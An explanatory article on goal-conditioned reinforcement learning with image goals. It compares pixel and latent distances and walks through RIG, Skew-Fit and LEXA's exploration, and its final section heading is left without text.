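# Image goals and latent distances in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

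## Goals given as images and the distances used to compare them

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm, learns one rule for reaching many goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent for a single task, but here the goal is an extra input that can change from one attempt to the next. The goal may be given as coordinates, a sentence, or a goal image, which is a picture of the situation the agent should bring about. For example, a user who wants a robot to clear a table can supply a photograph of the cleared table.

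To learn or plan from a goal image, most systems need a number that measures how far the current camera view is from it. They usually compute this number using an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a vector or a grid of vectors. This output is called the image's latent. A fixed formula, such as Euclidean distance, then compares the latents of the current and goal images to give the latent distance.

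### States, actions and goals

At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The agent also receives a reward $r_g(s_t,a_t)$, a number that depends on the goal $g$. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ is a rule for choosing actions that takes both the current observation and the goal as input. The return is the sum of the rewards in an attempt, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The goal-conditioned value function is the return to expect from a given state under a given policy:

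$$V^\pi(s,g)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_g(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

$Q^\pi(s,a,g)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed to $a$. Learning for many goals at once goes back to Kaelbling in 1993. According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a 2011 system still kept a separate value function for every goal, and in 2015 Schaul and colleagues proposed a single one that takes the goal as input.

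When goals are images, states usually are too. *VIP* (2022), for instance, defines both over colour images. Treating an image as the state is a simplification, since a single frame doesn't show how fast things are moving or what is behind the robot arm.

The simplest reward is $-1$ at every step until the agent reaches the goal. If the world is deterministic and the shortest route takes $k$ steps, the optimal value is $-(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, or $-k$ when $\gamma=1$. The optimal value function therefore depends only on the number of steps left. That number is one measure of task progress, meaning how much closer the world is to the intended outcome. Progress can also be measured from the true positions of the objects.

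With this reward, an agent that never happens to reach the goal receives only $-1$. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, showed the problem with a toy task in which the agent flips one of $n$ bits per action to match a random target pattern. A standard algorithm solved it only up to $n=13$. Their remedy was relabelling, which means reusing a recorded step for training as if the agent had been pursuing another goal. For example, a hockey player who shoots wide to the right has learned how to score in a net placed further right. The algorithm takes a stored step, replaces the original goal with a state the agent reached later in the same attempt, and recomputes the reward. This is valid because the goal affects the agent's choices but not the environment's dynamics, provided the learning algorithm can use steps that its current policy wouldn't have taken.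 With relabelling, the same algorithm solved the task for $n$ up to 50.

A reward such as $-\lVert s-g\rVert^2$ could instead give partial credit for getting closer to the goal. This works in the bit-flipping task. But in simulated pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that relabelling worked better with a simple success signal than with graded rewards. Their simulator supplied exact object positions, so graded rewards can be less effective than a success signal even when measurements are perfect.

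### Why use a picture

The main attraction of image goals is that nobody has to write a reward by hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention an earlier project whose cost function for stacking one brick on another had five terms that needed careful weighting. Image goals also remove the need to build an object tracker. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), who built RIG, an early system that practises on goals it generates itself, point out in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* that an explicit description of a scene has to change with the number and type of objects, whereas the image format stays the same. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used 224 by 224 pixel colour images as goals for mazes, block pushing, a rope and a pile of loose particles, whose "position" would be hard to specify conveniently in any other way.

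Image goals are convenient, but someone has to obtain the image. For the robot tests in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), by Bui, Gao and colleagues, a person first performed each task and photographed the result.

### Why not compare the pixels

The obvious distance between two images is the sum of squared differences between their pixels. A small invented example shows what goes wrong.

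In a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, a robot arm covers 400 pixels and a block covers a 4 by 4 square. Both have brightness 1, the table has brightness 0, and the task is to move the block to its position in the goal image. If the arm puts the block exactly there but stops in a pose that doesn't overlap the pictured arm, 400 pixels are dark that should be bright and another 400 are bright that should be dark, so the squared distance between the final image and the goal image is 800. If the arm instead matches the pictured pose but never touches the block, only the block's 16 current pixels and 16 intended pixels differ. The squared distance is then 32, which is 25 times smaller even though the block hasn't moved.

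The block adds 8 to the distance when it is one pixel to the side of its target, 16 at two pixels, 24 at three, and 32 at four or more, so a block right beside its target adds as much as one across the table. A lamp that brightens the 3,680 table pixels by 0.1 adds 36.8. A scene that matches the goal except for the lamp's light therefore scores worse than one without the lamp in which the block hasn't been moved.

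*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) reported that the robot's arm and its shadows dominate pixel error, so a common failure was for the planner to match the arm's position and disregard smaller objects. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect using the simulator's true physics instead of a learned model, which rules out prediction error as the cause. The robot had to push one of three objects 10 cm and leave it within 1 cm of its target. Planning on pixel distance succeeded in 16% of attempts, and excluding the robot's own pixels from the distance raised that to 95%.

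This was a harsh test, because the goal images contained no robot and the easiest way to match them was to drive the arm out of the frame. Pixel error can be good enough for a short push. In a separate pushing test on the robot that had supplied the training data, a conventional controller using pixel error succeeded 86 times in 100, against 92 for the full robot-aware system.

Pixel distance can also mislead the robot when a task requires an intermediate step. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) reports that minimizing pixel distance works for pressing a button, but when the robot must carry an object from A to B, it usually sends the arm straight to B. The arm should go to A first, which temporarily makes the image less like the goal. A better encoder doesn't automatically fix this.

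### Three ways to get an encoder

One way is to train the encoder to reconstruct images. The standard tool is the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. For an image $x$ the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every latent coordinate. A random draw from those Gaussians gives a latent $z$, and a second network, the decoder, tries to redraw the image from $z$. Training maximises

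$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian, $p(x\mid z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian, the prior. With $\beta=1$ this is the evidence lower bound, which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives as a floor under the log-probability that the model assigns to the data.

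The left-hand term measures reconstruction. If the decoder's output is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$, the term equals $-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ plus a constant, where $\hat x$ is the redrawn image (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Squared pixel error has therefore moved from the reward into the encoder's training, where a 16-pixel block still counts for 16 pixels. The other term is a penalty, for these Gaussians equal to $\frac12\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2)$. It pulls every image's Gaussian towards the prior, so that the latents fill the space without large empty regions where decoding would give nonsense. Nair and colleagues, who use the mean $\mu$ as the latent, found that distances in a plain autoencoder, which lacks this penalty, often led to no meaningful behaviour.

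Another approach drops the decoder and trains the encoder to make the future predictable. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder jointly with a latent world model, a network that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. The prediction loss is $\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the predicted and actual latents. On its own, this loss can be reduced to zero by mapping every image to the same vector. This failure, called collapse, would make the distance to every goal zero. To prevent it, *LeWorldModel* adds a term that projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection whose distribution doesn't look Gaussian.

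The remaining option is a frozen encoder, which has already been trained by others on other data and stays unchanged for the task. Zhou and colleagues use a frozen general-purpose vision network and train only the part that predicts the next latent. Their latent is a grid with one vector per image patch, so it preserves information about where things are. They argue that perception is a general skill, best learned from internet-scale data rather than afresh in each environment. Maes and colleagues object that such a system can never represent more than its encoder already does. They also report planning up to 48 times faster with their own small model, which summarises an image in a single vector.

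### Four formulas

Write $z$ for the current latent and $z_g$ for the goal latent. The usual distances are

$$d_{2}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i-z_{g,i})^2},\qquad d_{1}=\textstyle\sum_i |z_i-z_{g,i}|,$$

$$d_{\cos}=1-\frac{z^{\top}z_g}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_g\rVert},\qquad d_{A}=\sqrt{(z-z_g)^{\top}A\,(z-z_g)}.$$

Euclidean distance, $d_2$, gives every coordinate the same weight, regardless of what it encodes or how much it normally varies. Because it squares the differences, one large difference counts more than several small ones with the same total. The L1 distance, $d_1$, also weights coordinates equally, but it adds the absolute differences without squaring them, so a difference of 3 in one coordinate counts the same as a difference of 1 in each of three coordinates.

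Cosine distance compares the directions of two latent vectors and ignores their lengths. With a goal latent of $(3,4)$, the latent $(6,8)$ is at cosine distance 0 and Euclidean distance 5, while $(4,3)$ is at cosine distance 0.04 and Euclidean distance about 1.4. The two distances rank these candidates in opposite orders, so the choice between them matters if an encoder stores useful information in the length of its vectors.

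Mahalanobis distance, $d_A$, uses a matrix $A$ to reweight the coordinates. When $A$ is the inverse of a covariance matrix, the distance gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot, even though the task may depend on them. A gap of 1 counts as 10 in a coordinate with standard deviation 0.1, and as 0.1 in a coordinate with standard deviation 10. Nair and colleagues tried this distance with the variances from their encoder. In that case, a smaller distance means a higher probability for the goal latent given the current image, leaving aside a term that depends only on the variances. Euclidean distance worked better for them.

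All four formulas depend only on the two endpoints, so if a wall separates two places that look alike, none of them accounts for the detour around it.

### Where the goal latent enters

A goal latent can do three different jobs, and a bad distance doesn't harm them equally.

When the goal latent is an input to the policy, $\pi(a\mid z,z_g)$, it only has to differ between goals that require different actions. A policy that imitates demonstrations can be trained and run this way without computing any distance between latents.

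The latent distance is usually turned into a reward by negating it, $r=-d(z,z_g)$. The agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, so it can in principle learn to let the distance grow for a while if a large enough drop follows. RIG uses the goal latent both as an input to the policy and in the reward.

A planner can use the distance as a planning cost, the number it minimises when comparing candidate action sequences. For each candidate, the latent world model produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted latents $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_H$. The planner scores the rollout by, for example, $\lVert\hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$ and keeps the candidates with low scores. Because this score doesn't include a value function, the planner will pass over the right route if it first increases the distance and reduces it only after step $H$.

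### What a goal image leaves open

A goal photograph specifies every visible feature of the scene, including the block, the arm, the shadows and a stray mug, without indicating which ones matter. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) contrasts photographs with language. The instruction "Put the utensils, the napkin, and the plate on the table" doesn't say where the fork goes, while a photograph of the laid table specifies far more than anyone cares about.

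The goal behind a request is normally a set of acceptable states. Andrychowicz and colleagues write it as a test $f_g(s)$ that returns 1 for every acceptable state and 0 for the rest, and the test may concern a single coordinate. A goal image shows only one acceptable state, so a distance to it penalises the others. Ebert and colleagues give the example of a cup that should stand in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. They also note that a goal image can specify too little. A picture of a lifted object from one camera doesn't determine the object's intended position in three dimensions, so they used two cameras.

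In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) tested how much excess detail in a goal hurts performance, using lists of simulator variables instead of images. Agents trained to match a complete goal state succeeded in 24.5% of manipulation attempts, averaged over five learning algorithms. Agents that were also told which variables mattered reached 55.0%. In a point maze, where the state holds almost nothing irrelevant, the success rates were 47.2% and 47.5%, which is good evidence that the irrelevant variables caused the gap in manipulation. An image has no separate entry for the gripper, so a user could not exclude it from an image goal in the same way.

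There is less evidence for real images, but it supports the same conclusion. Bui and colleagues compared a policy that received a goal photograph with one that received a task name and two clicked points. With three objects on the table, the photograph policy moved the right object to its place in 4 of 10 trials and the clicked-point policy in 7 of 10. They suspect that the person preparing the photograph had nudged neighbouring objects and that the policy then attended to those shifts, but they didn't test this, and ten trials is a small sample. Sundaresan and colleagues tested policies in scenes with distractors, things that are visible and vary but are irrelevant to the task. Human raters scored a policy that followed hand-drawn sketches 1.63 times higher on spatial alignment than one that followed goal images. All of these image policies used the goal only as an input, so the problem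 lies in the goal image itself, and a better distance formula can at best compensate for it.

For latent distance to the goal to work as a reward or a planning cost, it should be smaller in situations with more task progress. This ordering is enough for a planner that only ranks candidates, but the size of the differences also matters for a reward, because the agent adds rewards up over time. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, state that planning with latent distances assumes this ordering, which held only close to the goal in the model they studied. Neither the reconstruction loss nor the prediction loss includes a term for the number of steps left to a goal, and a frozen encoder was not trained on the task. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a smaller distance means more progress for each encoder and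 task.

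## How RIG and Skew-Fit train a robot on imagined goals

RIG and Skew-Fit, two early methods from the same group at the University of California, Berkeley, use latent distance as a reward for robots learning from camera images. In both methods, the robot practises before anyone has specified its tasks, so it generates its own goals, tries to reach them and computes its own reward. If practice goes well, a user can later supply a new goal image and the robot will bring about the situation it shows.

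RIG stands for "reinforcement learning with imagined goals". An imagined goal is a random latent vector, so it doesn't require a photograph, and the scene it corresponds to may never have occurred.

### The training loop in RIG

The procedure that Nair and colleagues describe has six steps.

1. A random policy moves the arm while a camera records images: 100 for a simulated reaching task and 10,000 for the other simulated tasks.
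2. A variational autoencoder trains on these images, with the weight $\beta$ on its penalty term set to 5. As before, the latent is the encoder's mean, $z=\mu(s)$.
3. The algorithm fits a Gaussian with independent coordinates to the latents of the training images.
4. At the start of each attempt it draws a goal latent $z_g$ from this fitted Gaussian. The policy $\pi(a\mid z,z_g)$ chooses actions, with some random noise added, and every step goes into a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience.
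5. The algorithm samples steps from the buffer, swaps in new goals for some of them, computes the reward $r=-\lVert z'-z_g\rVert$ from the latent $z'$ of the next image, and updates the value function and the policy.
6. From time to time the autoencoder trains further on images that the policy has reached.

At test time the encoder turns the user's goal image into $z_g$ and the policy runs. The latent distance matters only during training.

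Step 3 fits a Gaussian to the latents because the autoencoder's penalty pulls each image's Gaussian towards the standard one but doesn't make the latents as a whole match it. Suppose one latent coordinate has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across the images. About 60% of draws from a standard Gaussian would land more than two of those standard deviations from the mean, where the encoder has placed almost no images. Draws from the fitted Gaussian mostly avoid these regions.

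The value update in step 5 minimises the Bellman error,

$$\tfrac12\Big(Q_w(z,a,z_g)-\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar w}(z',a',z_g)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $w$ are the network's weights and $\bar w$ marks a copy that the update treats as constant. The estimated value of an action should equal the reward it earned plus the discounted value of the best next action. This update can use steps that any earlier policy recorded, as relabelling requires.

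### Relabelling with goals from two sources

Hindsight experience replay takes its replacement goals only from states visited in the same attempt. RIG takes half of its replacement goals from later states in the attempt and half from the fitted prior, which can produce a goal anywhere in the latent space.

A reward based on latent distance varies with the goal, so one recorded step can yield any number of informative training examples when paired with goals sampled from the prior. If the reward only recorded success or failure, these goals would be of little use, because almost every step would fail at almost every goal and earn the same reward.

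To measure the effect, Nair and colleagues changed only the relabelling rule in a simulated pushing task. Relabelling from either source alone was much better than no relabelling, and the equal mixture was best by a large margin. In other tasks, where the algorithm had the true object positions, relabelling with later states alone often failed under a graded reward, while the mixture did reasonably well. Andrychowicz and colleagues' trouble with graded rewards may therefore have come partly from the goals they used for relabelling. Even so, the mixture with a success signal had the highest success rates in these tests.

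### Why Euclidean distance beat log-probability

The alternative to RIG's Euclidean reward was the negative Mahalanobis distance, which is linked to the probability that the encoder's Gaussian gives to the goal latent. With $n$ latent coordinates,

$$\log q(z_g\mid s)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(z_{g,i}-\mu_i(s))^2}{\sigma_i(s)^2}-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma_i(s)-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi .$$

The first sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and Euclidean distance is the case in which every $\sigma_i$ equals 1.

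In the pushing task, the Euclidean reward clearly outperformed the probabilistic version, although the probabilistic version looks better justified. Nair and colleagues suspect that small variances made some rewards very large, since the formula divides each gap by its $\sigma_i$. A value network then has to fit rewards of very different sizes.

Since $\sigma_i$, the encoder's uncertainty, depends on the current image, an agent can also shrink its Mahalanobis distance by moving to a state where $\sigma_i$ is larger, without getting closer to the goal. The Mahalanobis reward omits the term $-\sum\log\sigma_i$, which would penalise this.

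The same ablation included a pixel reward. Goals drawn from the prior have no image, so the researchers decoded one from each goal and measured squared pixel error against it. Latent distance led to faster learning in the pushing task, and it matched or beat both alternatives across three simulated tasks. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper for latent distance, because only the reward changed.

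### How well RIG worked

Nair and colleagues tested RIG in simulation on reaching, pushing one puck, pushing two pucks, opening a door and picking up a ball. They compared it with hindsight experience replay on raw images with pixel distance as the reward, with two methods based on other autoencoders, and with an "oracle" that had the true object positions. RIG outperformed the other image-based methods, even though they trained on real goal images from the test distribution and RIG had to generate its own. On the hardest tasks, only RIG and the oracle found workable solutions.

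RIG even beat the oracle when there were two pucks. Nair and colleagues think this is probably because a reward computed from positions has local optima, where any small change lowers the reward even though a higher one is possible elsewhere. In another test, the robot trained with two pucks and then faced scenes with none, one or two, and its performance didn't drop.

These simulated scores include the arm's distance to its own target as well as the objects' distances to theirs, so a policy can earn part of a good score by posing the arm correctly. The pushing test on a physical robot arm avoids this because the researchers measured by hand how far the puck ended from its target. Over 15 test rollouts per method, RIG left the puck 4.5 cm away on average (standard deviation 2.5), against 14.9 cm (standard deviation 5.4) for the pixel-distance baseline. The 10 cm gap is far too large to come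 from chance variation between rollouts, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if the robot trained again from scratch. The baseline also had no encoder, so the gap reflects RIG's latent policy input as well as its better reward.

Training took about 25,000 steps for pushing. Reaching took 10,000, or roughly an hour of robot time.

Accounts differ on how much help RIG had in simulation. Nair and colleagues write that a random policy gathered the images for pretraining. But *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019), a paper with mostly the same authors, states that RIG's autoencoder was pretrained on images sampled uniformly from each environment's possible states. Those images would show the puck all over the table, and goals drawn from the autoencoder's prior would be just as varied. A robot exploring on its own would have neither advantage. Nair and colleagues also trained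 the autoencoder only on images the policy itself had produced. This still gave a good policy, but the pushing version of that test used a goal area a quarter narrower than usual.

### How RIG's goals become repetitive

RIG can get stuck if its initial images lack variety. For example, a random policy rarely opens a door, so most of the recorded images show it closed. The autoencoder learns mainly about closed doors, and most goals drawn from its prior show closed doors too. The robot practises reaching those closed-door goals, which adds more closed-door images to the buffer.

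Pong and colleagues decoded the goals that RIG proposed when it trained without uniform pretraining. In the decoded goals, the door was always closed, the puck was often at its starting position, and the object to be picked up was always in the same place. The resulting policies reached only states close to where they had started.

### The objective of Skew-Fit

Skew-Fit is a change to how RIG selects goals. Pong and colleagues derive it from the mutual information between the state $S$ that the agent reaches and the goal $G$ that it was pursuing:

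$$I(S;G)=\mathcal H(G)-\mathcal H(G\mid S).$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. $\mathcal H(G)$ is large when the agent sets itself varied goals. $\mathcal H(G\mid S)$ is small when an observer could infer the agent's goal from the final state, as when the agent reliably reaches its goals.

With four possible goals, an agent that chooses among them evenly and always succeeds has $\mathcal H(G)=2$ bits and $\mathcal H(G\mid S)=0$, so its score, $\mathcal H(G)-\mathcal H(G\mid S)$, is 2 bits. If it ignores its goals, the final state gives no information about which goal it had, and the score is $2-2=0$. An agent that reliably reaches one goal and never tries another also scores 0, because $\mathcal H(G)=0$. RIG without varied images is close to this last case.

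The same quantity equals $\mathcal H(S)-\mathcal H(S\mid G)$, which shows why visiting many states isn't enough. An agent that only maximised $\mathcal H(S)$ would go everywhere, but a user couldn't send it to a particular place.

Pong and colleagues keep RIG's approach for the term $\mathcal H(G\mid S)$. Any probability model $q(G\mid S)$ satisfies $-\mathcal H(G\mid S)\ge\mathbb E[\log q(G\mid S)]$, so rewarding the agent with $\log q(G\mid S)$ raises a lower bound on $-\mathcal H(G\mid S)$. If $q$ is a Gaussian with unit variance in latent space, this reward is $-\tfrac12\lVert z-z_g\rVert^2$ plus a constant. The algorithm itself uses RIG's unsquared distance.

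The new part is how to increase $\mathcal H(G)$. Ideally, the robot would draw goals uniformly from all valid images, but it doesn't know which images are valid. Almost every random array of pixels is noise that no camera in the room could record.

### Giving rare images more weight

Skew-Fit approaches the uniform distribution using only images that the robot has already collected. Let $p(s)$ be the distribution of images in the buffer and $q(s)$ the density that the autoencoder assigns to a whole image. The method forms a skewed distribution

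$$p_{\text{skewed}}(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(s)\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad -1\le\alpha<0,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A negative exponent gives rare images a large weight. The autoencoder then trains on images from the skewed distribution, the robot pursues goals that reflect it, new images enter the buffer, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose 90% of the images in the buffer show a closed door and 10% an open one, each door position counts as a single state, and the autoencoder's densities match these shares.

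| $\alpha$ | Weight per closed image | Weight per open image | Closed after skewing | Open after skewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 3.16 | 75% | 25% |
| −1 | 1.11 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

With $\alpha=-1$ the skewed distribution is even after one round, but with $\alpha=-0.5$ it takes longer. If the robot reaches every goal it sets itself, the next buffer has the same proportions as the skewed distribution, and each round raises the ratio of closed to open to the power $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha=-0.5$ the ratio falls from 9 to 3, then to 1.73, then to 1.32, and it approaches 1.

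An exponent of $\alpha=-0.5$ is safer than $\alpha=-1$ when the density estimates are wrong. Suppose the autoencoder estimates that 99% of the images show the door closed and 1% show it open, when the true shares are 90% and 10%. With $\alpha=-1$, the reweighted shares are 8% closed and 92% open, which is more lopsided than the original buffer. With $\alpha=-0.5$, they are 47.5% closed and 52.5% open, close to the ideal even split.

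An autoencoder doesn't give $q(s)$ directly, so errors in the density are likely. Pong and colleagues estimate it by drawing ten latents $z_j$ from the encoder's Gaussian for the image and averaging $p(z_j)\,p(s\mid z_j)/q(z_j\mid s)$. The autoencoder trains without skewing for the first 5,000 steps, when these estimates are poorest.

Skew-Fit applies the weights by resampling. It draws images from the buffer with probability proportional to their weights and trains on them in the ordinary way. If it instead multiplied each image's gradient by its weight, a single image with a huge weight could dominate an update. Pong and colleagues found that with strong skewing, the variance of the gradients was "catastrophically large" under direct weighting but stayed close to that of ordinary training under resampling.

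### What the convergence result assumes

Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the skewed distribution converges to the uniform distribution over valid states. In the first of the proof's two parts, they show that if a continuous update raises the entropy of every distribution except the uniform one, repeating it brings the entropy to its maximum.

By the second part of the lemma, skewing can raise entropy if $\log p(s)$ and $\log q(s)$ have a positive covariance over the images in the buffer, meaning that the autoencoder on the whole assigns higher density to more common images. There is then some $a>0$ such that $p_{\text{skewed}}$ has a higher entropy than $p$ for every $\alpha$ between $-a$ and 0. The lemma doesn't give the size of $a$, so it doesn't guarantee that a fixed exponent will work in every round. In the example with the wrong densities, $\alpha=-1$ lowered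 the entropy even though the covariance was positive.

The proof also assumes unlimited samples, an autoencoder whose density covers every valid state, and a training step that doesn't lose entropy when it fits the skewed images. The most demanding assumption is that when the robot pursues a set of goals, the states it visits are at least as varied as the goals. Pong and colleagues acknowledge that if the policy ended in the same state whatever its goal, it would be hard for any procedure to reach the uniform distribution. At the start of training, a robot that can't yet open the door is in roughly that position. The result therefore explains why the goals should spread out once the robot can reach them, but it doesn't show that the robot will learn to reach them.

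### Results on pushing, lifting and a real door

Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with RIG and several exploration methods on simulated pushing, lifting and door opening. They trained every autoencoder alongside the policy, with no uniform set of images beforehand. They used $\alpha=-1$ for pushing and lifting and $\alpha=-0.5$ for door opening.

On the pushing task, the puck ended 4.9 cm from its target with Skew-Fit and 7.7 cm with RIG. On the lifting task, the distances were 1.8 cm with Skew-Fit and 3.7 cm with RIG. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) reprints these figures and reports distances of 2.3 cm for pushing and 1.4 cm for lifting with its own agent, LEXA.

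Target positions were spread evenly over a 30 by 20 cm pushing area, so a puck left at the centre would be 9.7 cm from its target on average, and one left anywhere else would be further away. RIG's 7.7 cm is only a little better than not touching the puck. Skew-Fit clearly moved the puck towards the target, though often not very precisely.

In the lifting task, Skew-Fit was the only method that learned to take the object into account at all. The researchers had made this easier by drawing a larger sphere around the cube so that the object took up more of the image. The sphere had no physical effect.

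In the real-world test, a robot arm had to pull a door open to the angle shown in the goal image, with no human-provided goals or rewards during training. RIG began to open the door consistently only after five hours, while Skew-Fit did so after three and succeeded on all test goals after five and a half. The first version of the Skew-Fit paper summarises this as 100% success and the final version as 95%. People judged success by eye on five goals at a time, so neither percentage is precise, but the two-hour difference in training time is substantial.

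Pong and colleagues also tested the autoencoder separately. They trained it on an unbalanced set of door images and measured its negative log-likelihood on a balanced set (lower is better). Ordinary training gave 20,178.0, Skew-Fit 20,175.9, and training on balanced images 20,175.4, so Skew-Fit closed most of the gap between unbalanced and balanced training.

### What each method improves

RIG removed the need for people to supply practice goals, and it replaced pixel distance with a reward that worked better in its tests. Skew-Fit keeps RIG's reward formula, $-\lVert z'-z_g\rVert$, but draws practice goals, replacement goals for relabelling and the autoencoder's training images from the skewed distribution.

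Skew-Fit can still affect the distances indirectly, since an encoder trained on more images of open doors may represent them better. In the pushing task, skewing roughly halved the final distance compared with $\alpha=0$. But varying $\alpha$ changed both the goals and the encoder's training images, so Pong and colleagues' results don't show how much each change contributed.

Choosing better goals doesn't correct a distance that measures the wrong thing. *ROLL* (2020) improved the reward by encoding only the objects, so the arm no longer affected the distance.

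### Later tests and successors

*Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) used Skew-Fit to explore and RIG to train a controller, then added a second policy that turned an instruction such as "move blue puck West" into a goal latent. Training the second policy required a reward computed from true object positions, because the latent distance doesn't measure whether an imagined goal matches the instruction.

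Some of RIG's imagined goals are impossible. Its prior treats latent coordinates as independent, so a sample can represent a scene in which an object floats or sits inside a wall. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) partly addressed this by conditioning the encoding on the first image of the attempt. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) went further by filtering the sampled goals with physical constraints and an estimate of whether the robot could reach them.

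Their comparison also shows that the advantage Pong and colleagues found for Skew-Fit over RIG doesn't carry over to every implementation and task. In pushing, RIG and Skew-Fit ended at nearly the same distance from the goal, about 0.11 and 0.10, against 0.04 with the physical constraints. In pick-and-place, Skew-Fit did worse than RIG, at 0.25 against 0.13.

One reason may be that Skew-Fit's weights are unstable. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) shows that Skew-Fit is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the reweighting of its data that is hardest for it. These weights are proportional to $e^{\ell(s)/\lambda}$, where $\ell(s)$ is the loss on an image and $\lambda$ limits how far the reweighted data can differ from the original data. If the loss is $-\log q(s)$, the weights become $q(s)^{-1/\lambda}$, which is Skew-Fit with $\alpha=-1/\lambda$.

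Castanet and colleagues warn that such weights can change abruptly when the model changes only slightly. For the door images, the log-likelihoods have a magnitude of about 20,000, so an error of 5 is only 0.025%. Yet it changes an image's weight by a factor of $e^5\approx148$ when $\alpha=-1$, and by about 12 when $\alpha=-0.5$. Castanet and colleagues instead compute the weights with a small neural network, which gives similar images similar weights.

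Other researchers found that Skew-Fit didn't explore far enough. In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) agree that it is less biased than RIG toward goals the agent has already mastered. But in mazes and block stacking, it explored less than their method, MEGA, which picks past states from the least visited regions as goals. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) used the original MEGA code to run Skew-Fit and MEGA for a million steps, and neither scaled to a maze with a four-legged robot or to stacking three blocks.

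More recent agents that practise without rewards often use contrastive reinforcement learning, as in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) and *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026). This approach trains a value function to distinguish between states the agent later reached and unrelated states, so it needs neither RIG's autoencoder nor a separate distance reward.

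## LEXA and the choice between cosine distance and step counts

RIG and Skew-Fit take their practice goals from images the robot has already collected, or from a model trained on those images, so the goals rarely lie far beyond its experience. LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), a 2021 agent, uses two policies, an explorer that looks for unfamiliar situations and an achiever that practises reaching the situations shown in the images collected along the way. As with RIG, users supply their own goal images only after training.

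*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, which introduced LEXA, compared two rewards for the achiever: a cosine similarity and a learned estimate of how many steps separate two images. Each clearly outperformed the other in some environments.

### A world model with memory

Both policies train inside a recurrent latent world model with four parts:

$$e_t=\mathrm{enc}(x_t),\qquad q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},e_t),\qquad p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad p(x_t\mid s_t).$$

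The encoder turns the image $x_t$ into a latent $e_t$. The network $q$ combines this latent with the previous model state and action to infer the current model state $s_t$. The dynamics network $p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ predicts the same state without the image, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the state. Training maximises an evidence lower bound, as in RIG's autoencoder, but over sequences of images and actions.

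The model state has a deterministic part, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and a random part $z_t$. Once the dynamics network predicts well, the agent can produce imagined rollouts without using the camera or the robot.

### The explorer

The explorer's reward measures how uncertain the agent is about what happens next. LEXA trains an ensemble of $K$ networks to predict the next $z$ from the current state. The networks start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where they have had enough data and to differ where they haven't. The reward is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the $N$ coordinates:

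$$r^e(s_t)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \mathrm{Var}_k\big[f(s_t,\theta_k)\big]_n .$$

If three networks predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a coordinate, the variance is about 0.007, compared with about 0.43 if they predict 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. The explorer gets a much larger reward for going there in the second case.

An older approach rewards prediction error, but Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) point out in *ALAN* that the agent can measure this error only after it sees the next state. Disagreement can be computed without the real outcome, so the explorer can learn in imagination to head for situations the robot has never recorded, and then go and record them. Without the separate explorer, LEXA no longer discovered the more interesting tasks in one environment.

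### The achiever and its two rewards

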